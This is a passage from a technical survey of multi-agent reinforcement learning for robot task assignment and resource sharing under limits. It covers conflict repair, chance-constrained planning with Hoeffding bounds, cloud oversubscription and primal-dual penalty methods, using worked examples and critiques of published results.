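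A mask also depends on estimated travel times, so an unexpected delay can make a permitted task impossible. Robots with different tasks can still collide on the way, a problem discussed in a later section.

### Conflicting assignments and how to repair them

Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* that learned allocators often struggle to guarantee conflict-free assignments and sometimes have lower success rates than auctions. They were proposing a rival method, which groups tasks into clusters and auctions the clusters to robots. But the 61 per cent chance of a conflict in the example above shows that their first objection is serious for robots that choose independently.

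One fix is to have the network score the options and an exact solver choose the assignment. Suppose the network gives robot 1 scores of 0.9 for task A and 0.8 for task B, and gives robot 2 scores of 0.9 and 0.1. If each robot takes its highest-scoring task, both go to A. A solver that assigns one robot to each task sends robot 1 to B and robot 2 to A, because that assignment has a total score of $0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7$, while the reverse has $0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0$.

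*SADCHER* uses a looser form of matching because some of its tasks need several robots. The solver maximises the total score under three conditions: no robot gets more than one task, every team has all the skills its task requires, and only free robots and ready tasks take part. The solver may still assign two robots to a task that needs one, so the program then removes robots that add no necessary skill, starting with the one with the longest trip. The solver enforces the conditions across all the robots whatever scores the network gives, so poor scores lead to slow schedules but not to incomplete teams.

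Another repair is to assign the robots one after another. Youssef, Noureldin and Givigi (2026), in *ARMATA*, do this with a central program for teams that search separate areas. The program goes through the agents in a fixed order and gives each one an area, a starting corner and a scanning pattern. Since each choice depends on the earlier ones, the probability of a joint action is

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid s) = \pi(a_1 \mid s)\,\pi(a_2 \mid s, a_1) \cdots \pi(a_n \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

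This is a joint policy with correlated choices, so it can include a rule such as "robot 2 takes the task that robot 1 leaves". In the two-robot example, training could also teach the program to give robot 1 task B, even though task A is quicker for that robot. Youssef and colleagues claim that choosing in sequence prevents conflicts without explicit masking, but their method also excludes areas that already have an agent, which amounts to a mask.

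Both repairs require a central program with information about all the robots. *MDGAM* has no central program, so its agents send each other learned messages. The agents completed 82.9 tasks on average with these messages and 81.6 without them. The messages help agents coordinate, but they cannot rule out conflicts between agents that have lost contact.

### How learned allocators perform

The results below come from simulations, and a later section covers tests with factory robots. Lin and colleagues compared their policy with four baselines, using 100 simulated missions for each team size. The table gives the average makespan in time steps when half the tasks were data gathering.

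| Method | 12 boats, 50 tasks | 100 boats, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 75.9 | 87.3 |
| Greedy, each boat choosing for itself | 85.8 | 93.6 |
| Greedy, central planner | 101.8 | 91.4 |
| Auction (CBBA) | 90.5 | 105.3 |
| Hungarian algorithm, central planner | 109.0 | 99.5 |

The learned policy also had the lowest average makespan in every other combination of tasks and team sizes. It had trained with 12 to 30 boats and 75 to 150 tasks, so the largest test was far outside its training range. In that test, its lead over the best baseline fell from 11.5 to 4.6 per cent. Makespans had a standard deviation of about 25 steps, so an average lead of 4 steps over 100 missions could be due to chance.

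The Hungarian algorithm did badly partly because it relied on radio contact with a central planner. A boat could act only if its report reached the planner and the reply got back, whereas the learned policy ran on board. The algorithm also minimises the estimated cost of the current assignments, not the makespan. The boats could not observe the storms, but the policy had been trained on similar ones, so the conditions were uncertain rather than new.

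*SADCHER* uses imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. Bichler and colleagues solved 250,000 small problems exactly, each with 3 robots and 8 tasks, and trained the network to reproduce the solutions. On 500 new problems of the same size, its makespan averaged 6.8 per cent above the optimum, compared with 20.4 per cent for a greedy rule and 21.5 per cent for HeteroMRTA, an allocator trained by reinforcement learning. *SADCHER* took 22 milliseconds per decision. With 20 robots and more than 70 tasks, however, the greedy rule beat even a slower version of *SADCHER* that tried ten schedules and kept the best. Bichler and colleagues suspect that large teams need different rules from those in the three-robot examples.

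*MDGAM* did better than both auctions and other learned methods in tests with up to 10 agents. With 10 agents, 150 tasks and medium radio range, it completed 131.7 tasks on average, compared with 124.3 for the best auction-type method and 125.4 for CAM, another learned allocator. Using a network trained for four more or four fewer agents reduced performance by about 3 per cent, while changing the number of tasks reduced it by at most 0.7 per cent. The learned method took about 2 seconds per problem and the best auction about 3 minutes, but the network ran on a graphics processor and the auction on a single processor core.

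The comparisons for *ARMATA* are harder to interpret. With 12 agents and 180 areas, its routes had an average total length of 14.9, compared with 20.4 for CPLEX, an industrial solver that can prove solutions optimal. Even with 4 agents and 24 areas, the CPLEX routes were 64 per cent longer than those of *ARMATA*. If CPLEX had finished solving the same problem, its routes could not have been longer, so it must have stopped early or solved a different version. On the two largest sets, Youssef and colleagues gave CPLEX a random starting solution, which it failed to improve. *ARMATA* also found routes 13 to 39 per cent shorter than those of LKH-3, a heuristic routing solver that did not need to be given a starting solution.

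*ARMATA* also trains on total distance. Minimising total distance does not necessarily minimise mission time, although Youssef and colleagues say it would. If robot 1 in the two-robot example needs 6 minutes for task B, and robot 2 needs 6 minutes for task A, the greedy assignment has the lower total, 10 minutes against 12, but finishes after 9 minutes instead of 6.

### When demand changes

In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts*, Garces, Castro and colleagues (2026) argue that learned allocators can get worse when requests no longer follow the pattern in the training data. Before each decision, their alternative simulates 20 possible versions of the next hour, using learned forecasts of new requests rather than a trained policy network, and compares where each candidate assignment would lead. It assigns robots only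 requests that have already arrived, and it gives the forecasts less weight if recent ones were wrong. When a more urgent request comes in, it can withdraw an assignment that a robot has not started.

Garces and colleagues tested the system in simulation with real nursing requests from four hospital floors, including weeks of unusually high and low demand. They first worked out, separately for each type of robot, how many would have been enough on 99 per cent of past days. This gave 6 robots for monitoring patients and 2 for delivering medicines. When they simulated both types together, the fleet fell short of the target until they added a third delivery robot.

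With this fleet, almost every method, including a simple greedy rule, served all the requests, so the methods differed in waiting times. In the busiest weeks, the new system reduced the median of the daily average waits by about 5 per cent and the 95th-percentile wait by about 10 per cent.

Most of the benefit of adapting came from withdrawing assignments. In busy weeks, the average wait was 49.3 seconds without adaptation, 49.4 with reweighted forecasts alone, 46.8 with withdrawals alone and 46.0 with both. The system took about two minutes to plan each decision, which was acceptable only because requests arrived at least five minutes before a robot could start on them. None of the baselines was a trained policy network, so the experiment does not show how much the same changes in demand would worsen such a network's performance.

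## Sharing limited resources under uncertainty

Many agents can share a charger, a power line or a repair budget, but nobody knows in advance how much each agent will need. Planning for every agent's maximum use may leave most of the capacity idle, while planning for average use may let demand exceed the limit almost half the time.

*Constrained Multiagent Markov Decision Processes* (De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2021) surveys ways to plan for this uncertainty. These methods compute policies from a known model of each agent instead of learning them. They come first here because they show what a learned policy has to achieve.

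### Agents linked only by what they consume

In this model, each agent $i$ has its own Markov decision process, with its own states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Its actions do not change another agent's state or reward. The agents affect one another only through a consumption function $c_i(s_i, a_i)$, which gives the amount of a resource that agent $i$ uses when it takes action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. If $L$ units are available, an instantaneous constraint requires

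$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) \le L \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

and a budget constraint requires

$$\sum_{t=1}^{h} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(s_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) \le L \quad \text{over all } h \text{ steps}.$$

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Resources Allocation Optimization* (Hady, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes renewable from non-renewable resources. A cable's capacity is renewable because it is available again a minute later, whereas money spent on a repair is gone. The paper also distinguishes divisible resources, such as bandwidth, from indivisible ones, such as a machine. A task can also be modelled as a resource, with a budget of one unit that the first agent to start it uses up.

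Each agent could work out its best policy alone if there were no resource limits. With the limits, it also needs to know how much the others are using in total, but not how much each one is using. The best policy for the team may therefore depend on every agent's state. The model leaves out all other interactions between agents, so it suits electric cars that share a cable but not robots that block each other in a narrow aisle.

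### Which methods fit which limits

De Nijs and colleagues classify problems by five properties:

- **Communication.** In a connected system, the agents can communicate reliably while they operate, or a central controller decides for them. In a disconnected system, they must coordinate beforehand.
- **Observability.** A car can read its own battery level, but an inspector may have to infer a bridge's condition from noisy sensors.
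- **Strictness.** The limit may be soft or hard, as defined earlier.
- **Timespan.** A budget constraint requires the agents to keep track of what remains, while an instantaneous constraint does not.
- **Number of resources.** A grid may have a separate limit for every cable and every hour, while an advertising campaign may have just one budget.

Communication and strictness matter most for the choice of method.

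| | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected | Fixed shares based on average use | Fixed shares based on the most an agent could use |
| Connected | Fixed shares, or budgets that a controller reallocates at each step | Fixed shares, or a controller that can overrule the agents |

Methods that limit average resource use can handle many limits at once, and some work when states are partly hidden. Hard limits are much more difficult to enforce when states are hidden, because an agent unsure of its state may also be unsure how much an action will consume. De Nijs and colleagues found only one method for this case, and it only avoids forbidden states. They also found few methods for hard instantaneous limits, which surprised them because such limits don't depend on past use.

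### Fixing shares in advance

Fixing shares in advance, or preallocation, lets agents operate without communicating. For soft limits, a linear program can find the best shares. Its variables $x_{i,t}(s,a)$ are the probabilities that agent $i$ is in state $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$. The program maximises

$$\sum_{i,t,s,a} x_{i,t}(s,a)\, R_i(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,s,a} x_{i,t}(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le L_t \quad \text{for every } t,$$

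with further equations that keep the probabilities consistent with each agent's transitions. Both sums are linear in $x$, so a computer can find the optimum in polynomial time. The agents then follow their own policies, which may include random choices.

Under a hard limit, any agent with even a small chance of using the resource at a given step must hold a share for that step, because limiting only average use could still let agents exceed the limit. This adds a yes-or-no variable for each agent and step, or 9,600 variables for 100 cars and the 96 quarter-hours of a day. In the worst case, the time to find the best allocation grows exponentially with the number of these variables. *Resource-constrained Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (de Nijs, 2019) proposes a faster method that hands out shares one at a time, wherever they add most to expected reward, and then swaps shares between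 agents if that helps. It runs in polynomial time but may miss the best allocation.

Hard shares can waste a lot of capacity. Suppose 100 electric vehicles share a supply of 50 units, and each vehicle needs one unit with probability 0.5, independently of the others. To rule out an overload without communication, the operator can give only 50 vehicles the right to charge. On average, half of those vehicles need to charge, so 25 units go unused even though other vehicles are waiting.

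### From average use to overload risk

Suppose instead that all 100 vehicles may charge whenever they need to. Average demand is exactly 50 units, so the soft limit holds. But demand equals 50 units only about 8 per cent of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be higher or lower, so it exceeds 50 units about 46 per cent of the time.

The operator can reduce this risk by planning for a lower average. *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs* (De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues, 2017) calculates how much lower it must be using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a sum of independent quantities lies far above its average.

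Let $X_i$ be agent $i$'s consumption at one step, between 0 and $c_i^{\max}$. Let $X$ be the total, $\mu$ its average and $r$ the safety margin. For any positive number $u$,

$$\mathbb{P}(X \ge \mu + r) \;\le\; e^{-ur}\, \mathbb{E}\big[e^{u(X-\mu)}\big] \;=\; e^{-ur} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{u(X_i-\mu_i)}\big] \;\le\; \exp\!\Big(-ur + \frac{u^2}{8} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i^{\max})^2\Big).$$

The first step uses Markov's inequality: the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. The equality in the middle is where independence enters, because only for independent quantities does the average of the product always equal the product of the averages. The last step uses the fact that each $X_i$ has a limited range. Choosing the value of $u$ that makes the bound smallest gives

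$$\mathbb{P}(X \ge \mu + r) \le \exp\!\left(\frac{-2r^2}{\sum_i (c_i^{\max})^2}\right).$$

For an overload risk of at most $\alpha$, the operator sets the right-hand side equal to $\alpha$ and solves for $r$. The average must then stay below the reduced limit

$$L^* = L - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i^{\max})^2}.$$

With 100 vehicles, one unit each and a risk of 1 per cent, the margin is $\sqrt{100 \times 4.605 / 2} \approx 15.2$. The operator must therefore plan for an average of about 34.8 units instead of 50. It can do this by letting each vehicle that needs power charge with probability 0.696.

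Hoeffding's inequality holds for every distribution with the given ranges, so its bound is often looser than necessary. In this example, the exact overload risk is only about 0.06 per cent at an average of 34.8, and would still be just below 1 per cent at an average of 39.

De Nijs and colleagues therefore raise the reduced limit step by step. They compute policies for the current limit, simulate them many times, and estimate how far the limit could rise before overloads became too frequent. They then move the limit towards that estimate and repeat. In their tests, this traded reward against risk more efficiently than earlier planners did. But the 2021 survey points out that the relaxed limit loses the strict guarantee because it depends on simulated estimates.

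The margin is a smaller share of capacity in larger fleets. With 10,000 vehicles and 5,000 units, the margin for the same risk is about 152 units, or 3 per cent of capacity instead of 30 per cent. With four robots and two chargers, the margin would be about three chargers, which is more than the two available, so the bound is useless.

The calculation also covers only one moment. To keep the chance of any overload during a day below 1 per cent, the operator can divide that risk equally among the day's 96 quarter-hours. By Boole's inequality, this is enough even if demand at different times is related, but it lowers the permitted average to about 28.6 units.

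### When demand is correlated

Vehicles that act independently can still have related demand. Suppose each vehicle charges with probability 0.3 on mild evenings and 0.78 on cold ones, and one evening in ten is cold. Average demand over all evenings is 34.8, which meets the reduced limit, but on cold evenings it is 78 and an overload is almost certain. The overall risk of overload is therefore about 10 per cent, ten times the intended maximum.

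If the vehicles know the weather, the operator can apply the reduced limit to cold and mild evenings separately. Given the weather, the vehicles' choices are independent again, so the bound holds. De Nijs (2019) uses a similar idea when supply is uncertain. If wind power provides 30 units on calm evenings and 70 on windy ones, with equal probability, a plan for the average of 50 exceeds the supply on calm evenings and leaves power unused on windy ones. De Nijs adds the shared weather state to each agent's own state, so the agent's policy can respond to the supply. For the 100 vehicles, the reduced limit is 14.8 on calm evenings and 54.8 on windy ones.

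An overload can also make the agents' demands depend on each other. De Nijs justifies the independence assumption by supposing that exceeding the limit has no consequences for the agents. But if a breaker trips at six and every vehicle has to try again at seven, their demands at seven are no longer independent.

Without any assumption about how the vehicles' demands are related, the operator can use only Markov's inequality. To guarantee that the chance of 51 or more vehicles charging is at most 1 per cent, average demand must not exceed 0.51 vehicles. This limit is impractically low, but it cannot be raised without further information. If exactly 51 vehicles charge on one evening in 100 and none charge otherwise, the average is 0.51 and the overload risk is already 1 per cent.

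Correlation can also help, as it did when the four robots took turns at the chargers. If half the vehicles charge only on odd dates and the other half only on even dates, at most 50 charge at once.

### Allocating during operation

If the vehicles can communicate, a controller can wait for their charging requests before allocating power. It lets every vehicle charge if 43 ask, and turns seven away if 57 ask. In the example, this serves 48 vehicles on average and never overloads the supply.

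| Method | Average number charging | Overload risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hard shares for 50 vehicles | 25 | 0 |
| Average limit from Hoeffding's inequality | 34.8 | 0.06% |
| Average limit from the exact distribution | 39 | 0.98% |
| Average limit equal to capacity | 50 | 46% |
| Controller that knows the requests | 48 | 0 |

De Nijs calls such a controller an arbiter. Each agent proposes an action and estimates the return it expects from each alternative. If the proposals together exceed the limit, the arbiter chooses the permitted combination with the highest total expected return. In the earlier example of four robots on a 30-kilowatt cable, suppose that charging now instead of later is worth 9, 7, 4 and 2 to the robots, and each would draw 10 kilowatts. The arbiter lets the first three charge and makes the fourth wait.

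This enforces a hard limit on the whole team, but only if a safe alternative always exists. For example, a heater can usually switch off for a few minutes, causing some discomfort. The arbiter must also finish its calculation before the next step. With one resource, the calculation time grows in proportion to the number of agents. With several resources, the arbiter may have to use an approximate answer.

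Agents can also plan for the arbiter's decisions. In repeated simulations, each agent estimates how often the arbiter would overrule it and adjusts its policy. A robot that rarely gets power at six might learn to charge at four. This process worked well in a simulated heating system with limited power, but de Nijs and colleagues know of no guarantee on the quality of its solutions, so it may stop at a poor one.

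Recalculating fixed shares at every step is not a safe substitute for such planning. De Nijs proves that the results can be arbitrarily poor, because the policies ignore what happens if an agent later gains or loses a share.

Other methods do some calculations in advance and make the final allocation during operation. For online advertising, Boutilier and Lu proposed in 2016 calculating beforehand how much each possible budget would be worth for each user. At every step, a controller redistributes the remaining money according to the users' current interest. In their version, the advertiser's spending stays within the budget only on average.

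Allocation during operation is vulnerable to false reports when the agents represent people. For example, households that want more power may exaggerate how urgently they need it. De Nijs expects real systems will have to deal with this.

### Learning to share a cloud

The planning methods above need the transition probabilities and rewards of every agent in advance. Hady and colleagues argue that classical optimisation also works poorly when demand changes quickly or no central program has all the information. Reinforcement learning can find policies without being given a model, but in 2021 de Nijs and colleagues still described safe learning for several agents as under-explored.

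Cloud computing offers a good test. Providers rent out virtual machines, which run on the providers' physical machines. Customers usually request enough processor cores for their busiest hour and use fewer most of the time, so a provider can accept more requests than its machines could serve if everyone used their full allowance at once. This is called oversubscription, and it resembles overbooking flights. The earlier paper *Overcommitment in Cloud Services* treated it as a packing problem with a limit on the probability of overload, without a learned policy.

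*Learning Cooperative Oversubscription for Cloud by Chance-Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead trains one agent for each customer to choose what fraction of the requested cores to reserve. If a customer asks for 10 cores and the agent chooses 0.6, the provider reserves six, but the customer can still use all 10 when the machine has room. The agents share a reward equal to the number of cores left for new customers.

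Coordination helps because customers have different busy hours. Suppose an email service uses 10 cores by day and 2 at night, while a backup service does the reverse. Reserving enough cores for each customer's peak would take 20, but the two services together never use more than 12.

The safety limit concerns "hot" machines, whose actual use reaches a set fraction of their capacity and which are therefore more likely to crash. Let $H_k$ be the share of time that machine $k$ is hot. The provider requires

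$$\mathbb{P}(H_k < \delta) \ge p \quad \text{for every machine } k.$$

For example, with $\delta = 0.05$ and $p = 0.95$, each machine must have at least a 95 per cent chance of being hot less than 5 per cent of the time. A large cloud has thousands of such limits. Sheng and colleagues replace them with a single limit on $H$, the share of time that at least one machine in the cluster is hot. If $H$ is below $\delta$, every $H_k$ is too.

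They then use Markov's inequality to replace the probability with an average:

$$\mathbb{P}(H \ge \delta) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[H]}{\delta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[H] \le (1-p)\,\delta \quad \text{is sufficient}.$$

In the example, the cluster may be hot for only 0.25 per cent of the time on average. This argument still holds if all the customers become busy together because, unlike the Hoeffding bound, it does not assume that they are independent.

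The drawback of the new test is that it is conservative. Suppose a cluster has 100 machines, and each is hot 0.1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each machine is far below the 5 per cent threshold, but at least one is hot 9.5 per cent of the time, so the cluster fails.

During training, the algorithm subtracts a penalty whenever the cluster is hot and adjusts the size of the penalty, an approach that the next section explains. It also estimates the team's future reward as a sum:

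$$Q(s, \mathbf{a}) = Q_c(s) + \sum_{i} m_i\, Q_i(o_i, a_i).$$

Here $Q_c$ depends on the state of the cluster and $Q_i$ on customer $i$'s observation and action, while $m_i$ is 1 if that customer has a request and 0 otherwise. Because the estimate is a sum, the agents can maximise it by each maximising their own term, so no central program has to search through all joint actions.

In tests on an internal cloud platform and public data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Sheng and colleagues report 20 to 86 per cent better utilisation than the methods they compared with theirs, depending on the safety level. They prove that a policy which meets the average limit also meets the original limits for all machines, but not that training will find such a policy. A provider would still have to measure how often the trained agents overload a machine.

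Several of the same researchers later moved away from reinforcement learning. *COIN* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that constrained reinforcement learning may fail to converge when cost and risk compete, and that it is hard to train and deploy on a live service. Their method learns from past records instead. The records don't include the ideal amount to reserve, so the policy learns to imitate actual use, subject to a limit on the probability of congestion.

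Wang and colleagues turn this probability into a limit on the average by assuming that use follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. For a risk of 1 per cent, the average must stay 2.33 standard deviations below capacity. In the vehicle example, where the standard deviation is about 5, this limits the average to 38.4. That wastes less capacity than Hoeffding's 34.8, but it relies on the bell curve, which would not fit demand with one peak for mild evenings and another for cold ones. Wang and colleagues report that resource efficiency and safety improved about three- to fourfold in many tests, which covered airline ticketing and cloud services.

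### Repairing robots with a limited budget

*Capacity-Aware Planning and Scheduling in Budget-Constrained Multi-Agent MDPs* (Vora, Shomorony and Ornik, 2025) considers two shared resources at once. A factory has $n$ robots that wear out at random, $r$ technicians who can each repair one robot per step, and a budget of $B$ repairs for the whole period. The aim is to delay the first robot failure for as long as possible.

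With 100 robots and 30 technicians, there are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ ways to choose which 30 robots to repair at one step. Vora and colleagues avoid this search by dividing the robots into groups, one for each technician. Each group mixes robots that wear out quickly with robots that last longer, so the groups have similar needs, and each gets a share of the budget in proportion to its size. The researchers then use meta-learning, training one policy on many different groups and budgets so that it can adapt to each group with a little extra training.

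In each group, the policy can repair one robot or do nothing, so $r$ is a hard limit on the number of technicians the whole team can use. As is usual with fixed shares, a technician with nothing to do cannot help another group. The repair budget is less strictly enforced. The policy observes how many repairs remain and receives a penalty for exceeding the budget, but the method does not block repairs when the budget runs out. Removing the repair action at that point would make the budget a hard limit too.

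Vora and colleagues ran 100 simulations of up to 100 steps for each of several fleet sizes, with a budget of 10 repairs per robot. The table shows the average number of steps before the first failure.

| Method | 10 robots, 3 technicians | 100 robots, 30 technicians | 1,000 robots, 300 technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed groups with meta-learning | 80.4 | 80.8 | 35.0 |
| Random groups with meta-learning | 72.3 | 37.7 | 32.6 |
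| Auction | 33.5 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| One learned policy for all robots | 33.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

For the largest fleet, careful grouping made little difference. The calculation took about five minutes on a laptop, and its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of robots.

The reported repair counts, however, cast doubt on these comparisons. With 100 robots, the new method used only 28.8 repairs on average from a budget of 1,000. At least 71 robots would therefore have had no repair, yet the fleet supposedly ran for 81 steps without a failure. With only two robots, the same method used 18.3 repairs and lasted just 44.4 steps.

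A possible explanation is that some results describe one group instead of the whole fleet. A group of three or four robots would have a budget of about 33 repairs, close to the 28.8 reported. If the survival times also describe single groups, the comparison with methods that had to keep every robot running is unfair. But Vora and colleagues define both measures for the whole fleet, so the paper alone does not show which reading is correct.

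### Power grids

In power grids, the shared resource may be the capacity of a local cable or the electricity available at a given moment. De Nijs and colleagues describe how electric cars, heat pumps and air conditioners can help by shifting when they use electricity. A parked car often needs less time to charge than it spends plugged in, and a house stays warm for a while after its heating stops.

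Grid limits can be soft or hard. A short overload may only warm a cable slightly, while a longer one can shorten its life. But a limit that prevents blackouts has to be hard. Many devices respond to the same weather, so the correlation problem from the vehicle example is likely to arise in practice.

*Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025) surveys safe learning for applications from frequency regulation to demand management. Frequency regulation keeps supply and demand in balance from moment to moment, while demand management can shift consumption over hours. The survey covers single-agent and multi-agent methods, as well as runtime assurance, which checks or corrects a controller's actions during operation. Jin identifies the size of real grids, uncertainty and integration with existing equipment as remaining challenges.

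A power cut can disable the network that the devices need to coordinate, so De Nijs suggests keeping fixed shares as a backup. In the vehicle example, a controller could serve 48 vehicles on average while the network works. If the connection fails, only the 50 vehicles with reserved shares could still charge when they need to. This would roughly halve the average number charging, to about 25, but still prevent an overload.

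## Learning with adjustable penalties

The cloud method above subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the cluster is hot, and it changes the size of the penalty during training. Algorithms that do this are called primal-dual methods. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2022) describes them as the main strategy in the literature for learning under constraints in teams. They are popular partly because they turn a problem with limits into one that ordinary reinforcement learning can handle.

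### From a limit to a penalty

For one cost with limit $d$, the Lagrangian combines the reward and the limit in a single number:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the multiplier. While it stays fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ is an ordinary learning problem with the reward $r - \lambda c$. A primal-dual method alternates between two updates:

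$$\pi_{k+1} \approx \arg\max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda_k), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi_{k+1}) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier rises if the new policy exceeds the limit and falls if the policy stays below it. The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. If there are several limits, each has its own multiplier.

In the earlier two-aisle example, the robot can make ten deliveries per shift with one near miss in the busy aisle, or six with none in the quiet aisle. The limit is 0.25 near misses per shift. Suppose the robot always takes the aisle with the higher penalised reward, and $\alpha = 3$.

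| Shift | Multiplier | Busy aisle, after penalty | Quiet aisle | Choice | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 | Busy | $0 + 3 \times 0.75 = 2.25$ |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.75 | 6 | Busy | $2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5$ |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6 | Quiet | $4.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = 3.75$ |
| 4 | 3.75 | 6.25 | 6 | Busy | $3.75 + 2.25 = 6$ |

The robot then takes the quiet aisle for three shifts, the multiplier falls back to 3.75, and the cycle repeats. Over each cycle of four shifts, the robot averages 0.25 near misses and seven deliveries, the same as the best random policy. But the robot doesn't follow that policy in any single shift. If an engineer stopped training after shift 4, the robot would always take the busy aisle and have four times the permitted number of near misses.

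Gu and colleagues explain why the multiplier leads to the right policy in principle. A large enough multiplier can make $L$ arbitrarily low for any policy that breaks the limit. If a policy respects the limit, the multiplier that lowers $L$ most is zero, which leaves only the reward. The policy with the highest $L$ against the worst multiplier is therefore the best feasible one. Algorithms, however, search for the multiplier with the lowest $L$ against the best policy. Kushwaha and colleagues note that this reversed problem has the same value as the original only under certain conditions. Teams can violate these conditions, as the next section shows. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues warn that for one class of constrained games the mismatch in values makes such methods "inapplicable and potentially unsafe".

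### The multiplier as a price

Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as the price of violating a constraint. In the aisle example, the multiplier settles around 4, which means that loosening the limit would gain about four deliveries for each additional near miss. Raising the limit from 0.25 to 0.35 near misses per shift, for instance, would let the robot average 7.4 deliveries instead of 7. A manager can use the multiplier to judge whether a limit is worth the lost deliveries. If the multiplier stays at zero, the limit makes no difference.

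When agents share a resource, one price can coordinate them. Four robots on the 30-kilowatt cable each draw 10 kilowatts when charging, and charging now is worth 9, 7, 4 and 2 to them. The cost is the number of robots that charge, the limit is 3 and the step size is 1.5. At a price of 0, all four charge, so the price rises to 1.5. All four still charge, so it rises to 3. The fourth robot now waits, exactly three charge, and the price stops changing. The arbiter in the previous section chose the same allocation, but here no robot had to reveal how much it valued power.

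Unlike the arbiter, the price doesn't block anything. The cable was overloaded twice before the price reached 3, and it would be overloaded again if the fourth robot's battery ran low and charging became worth 5 to it. Such overloads would trip the breaker on a real cable, whereas in a simulator they only inform the next update.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues built multipliers into MAPPO, the method described in the first section. MAPPO-Lagrangian trains one central critic for the team's reward and a separate cost critic for every cost of every agent. The cost critics supply cost advantages, which measure how much more an action cost than expected. Each agent $i$ then uses the combined advantage

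$$A_i^{(\lambda)} = A_i - \sum_j \lambda_j^i\, A^i_{c_j}$$

in the clipped update. Suppose an action brought 3 more reward than expected but also 0.5 more cost. With a multiplier of 4, the combined advantage is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the action becomes more probable. With a multiplier of 8, it is $-1$, so the action becomes less probable.

The agents update one after another in a random order. If robot 1's update raises the probability of an action it took from 0.5 to 0.6, the algorithm multiplies robot 2's reward advantage at that time step by $0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2$. Robot 2 thus adapts to robot 1's updated policy.

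The published pseudocode leaves some doubt about how the multipliers work in practice. It resets them to zero before every agent's update and calculates the combined advantage before adjusting them, so the penalty would never take effect if the steps were followed literally. Gu and colleagues presumably intend the advantage to be recalculated as the multipliers change. Their settings also include a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78 and a multiplier step size of 0.001, which suggests that the program starts from a tuned penalty and changes it slowly.

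The proof that every policy stays within the limits during training applies to the idealised algorithm, not to MAPPO-Lagrangian. Gu and colleagues describe MAPPO-Lagrangian's safety as "soft". They acknowledge that its five gradient steps per batch can be too few early in training and suggest taking more if necessary.

Each multiplier in this design also weights only one agent's own cost. In the earlier example of four robots that toss coins to decide whether to charge, nothing would therefore raise the multipliers, however often the robots blocked the aisle.

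### Prices without a central trainer

Sometimes no central program can collect everyone's data. Lu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decentralized Policy Gradient Descent Ascent for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented a method for this case in 2021. All agents observe the state and the joint action, but each agent's rewards and costs are private. Those costs may depend on what the whole team does. Each agent has multipliers for its own limits and keeps a copy $\theta_i$ of the policy parameters of the entire team. It updates this copy by

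$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_{j} W_{ij}\,\theta_j - \beta\, \vartheta_i,$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ gives to neighbour $j$'s copy, $\beta$ is the step size and $\vartheta_i$ is a running estimate of the whole team's gradient. Averaging with neighbours gradually brings the copies together.

Gu and colleagues object that consensus forces neighbouring agents to share parameters, which can rule out better solutions. However, Lu and colleagues define each copy as the combined parameters of all the agents, so two robots can agree on a copy and still follow different policies. The size of these copies is a more serious problem. If 20 robots each have a policy with 10,000 parameters, every robot has to store 200,000 numbers and exchange them with its neighbours in every round.

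Lu and colleagues prove that the method finds an approximate stationary point, within a tolerance $\epsilon$, in a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^4$. Halving the tolerance therefore takes up to 16 times as many iterations. Two earlier centralised methods in their comparison have rates of $1/\epsilon^6$ and $1/\epsilon^8$. At a stationary point, small changes to the policy bring no first-order improvement, but it may not be the best feasible policy. For example, a fleet could settle on a poor division of the aisles because every small change makes things worse, even though a complete reorganisation would help.

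Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, consider limits on the average cost of the whole team. Each agent can measure only its own part of that cost. It keeps its policy to itself but exchanges critic parameters and an estimate of the common multiplier with its neighbours. It averages the multiplier estimates it receives and then corrects the result using its own cost:

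$$\hat\lambda_n \leftarrow P_\Lambda\Big[\sum_{m} \xi_{nm}\,\hat\lambda_m + \alpha_t\,(\hat G_n - b)\Big].$$

Here $\xi_{nm}$ are the averaging weights, $\hat G_n$ is agent $n$'s estimate of its own average cost, $b$ is the team's limit, $\alpha_t$ is the step size at time $t$, and $P_\Lambda$ keeps the estimate within a fixed range.

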